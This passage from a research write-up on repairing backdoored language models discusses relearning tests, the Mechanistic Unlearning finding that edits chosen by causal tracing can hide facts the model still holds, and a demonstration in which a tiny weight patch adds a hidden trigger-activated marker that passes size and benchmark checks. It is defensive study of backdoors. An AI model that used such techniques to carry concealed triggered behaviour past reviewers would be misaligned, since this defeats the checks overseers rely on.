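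The clean model is an essential control for this test on a language model. Chat models can learn a new backdoor from a hundred examples, so a return to a high ASR might only mean that the training was long enough to plant the backdoor again. For a fair comparison, the defender trains the repaired model and a clean reference model on the same examples and compares their ASRs every few steps. If no clean reference model is available, the defender can measure how quickly the repaired model learns an unrelated backdoor of the same type. This is a rougher comparison, since some triggers and behaviours are easier to learn than others.

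The test matters even if the attacker never gets access to the repaired weights. Owners often fine-tune a model again, and the new data could contain something close to the old trigger and behaviour. An attacker who can change the weights could plant a new backdoor anyway, so the test is a poor measure of the added danger in that case.

### Where the edit is made affects relearning

*Mechanistic Unlearning*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, gives the best evidence that the choice of components can affect how long a change lasts. The experiment edited facts about athletes in three language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, so that a model would, for example, name the wrong sport for a basketball player. It compared two ways of choosing which components to fine-tune, with the same number of trainable weights for each:

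- Causal tracing chooses components by their effect on the model's answer.
- The fact-lookup method chooses the MLP layers where information about the athlete's sport first appears. To find them, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the model's activations, and looked for the layers where accuracy rose quickly.

The researchers then retrained each edited model on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models recovered as much as 63% of the facts they were supposed to have lost after edits located by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup layers.

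Two other tests support this. On multiple-choice versions of the question, the models with edited fact-lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 points more often than any others. After edits located by causal tracing, the classifiers could still identify the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. *Mechanistic Unlearning* concludes that causal tracing tends to select components that turn stored knowledge into an answer, so changing these can hide a fact that the model still holds.

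The same mistake is possible with backdoors, since activation patching can also select components that only help write the attacker's output. Fine-tuning only those components could hide the backdoor while the model still detects the trigger. This suggests finding and training the components where information about the trigger first influences the answer.

However, the comparison is limited because facts and backdoors differ. A model usually learns a fact from many differently worded passages and can use it in many kinds of question, while a backdoor may link one phrase to one response, so there may be no separate lookup stage to find. The classifiers also depended on knowing that each athlete played one of three sports, and a defender may have nothing similar to look for between a trigger and a refusal.

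The relearning test doesn't transfer directly to backdoors either. It works because knowing one athlete's sport doesn't help much in predicting another's, so if retraining on half of the facts also recovers the other half, that suggests the model still held them. A backdoor is a single rule, so training on half of the triggered prompts teaches the rule for the other half, whether or not any of the old backdoor remains. *Mechanistic Unlearning* rejected the relearning test for the same reason when it edited every basketball player at once. On a more varied set of facts, the test couldn't distinguish the methods because retraining recovered hardly any of the facts after any of the edits.

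One test would be to plant many unrelated backdoors, remove them all, and then retrain the model on half of them. If the other half returned, but did not appear in a clean model given the same training, the repair had only suppressed them. The test could also compare repairs that fine-tune different sets of components, by measuring how much of the backdoor behavior returned after each.

### A small edit can carry a second behaviour

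A repair that changes very few weights can still add something harmful. Mendoza-Smith demonstrated this in November 2026 with a patch for the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B. Another group had used GPT-6 Astra to write the original patch directly into the weights, and it greatly improved the model's mathematics. The patch changed 130,188 weights (0.016% of the model), all of them output weights of 128 MLP neurons in two layers.

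Mendoza-Smith changed only those same weights so that the model also wrote a harmless marker phrase when a prompt ended with a particular tag.

| | Unpatched model | Original patch | Patch with hidden marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 7.7% | 51.5% | 50.5% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | – | 67.6% | 68.6% |
| Marker on prompts with the tag | – | 0% | 94.7% |
| Marker on prompts without the tag | – | 0% | 0% |

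The last two rows come from 283 instruction-following prompts. The marker also never appeared in 2,000 answers to untagged mathematics problems. Someone who checked only the size of the patch and its effect on mathematics would find no sign of the second behaviour.

This test used one small model, one patch and a harmless marker, so it doesn't show how often such patches occur or how hard they are to detect. Mendoza-Smith found the new values by training and did not ask a language model to write them. The effect on other abilities is uncertain, since the data are consistent with a loss of up to 7.6 points in instruction following.

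The result shows that the size of a backdoor repair is not evidence of its safety. *SafeSeek* reports that its restricted repair trained about 1% of the model's weights. For Llama, that is about 80 million weights, roughly 600 times as many as Mendoza-Smith's patch changed. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones can confirm that only the selected components changed, but that patch would pass this check too.

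The risk of a planted behaviour is greatest when the repair comes from someone else or from another AI model. It is lower when defenders do the fine-tuning themselves on data they have inspected. They should still test the repaired model on harmless requests that contain the old trigger, in case it has learned to refuse whenever the trigger appears.
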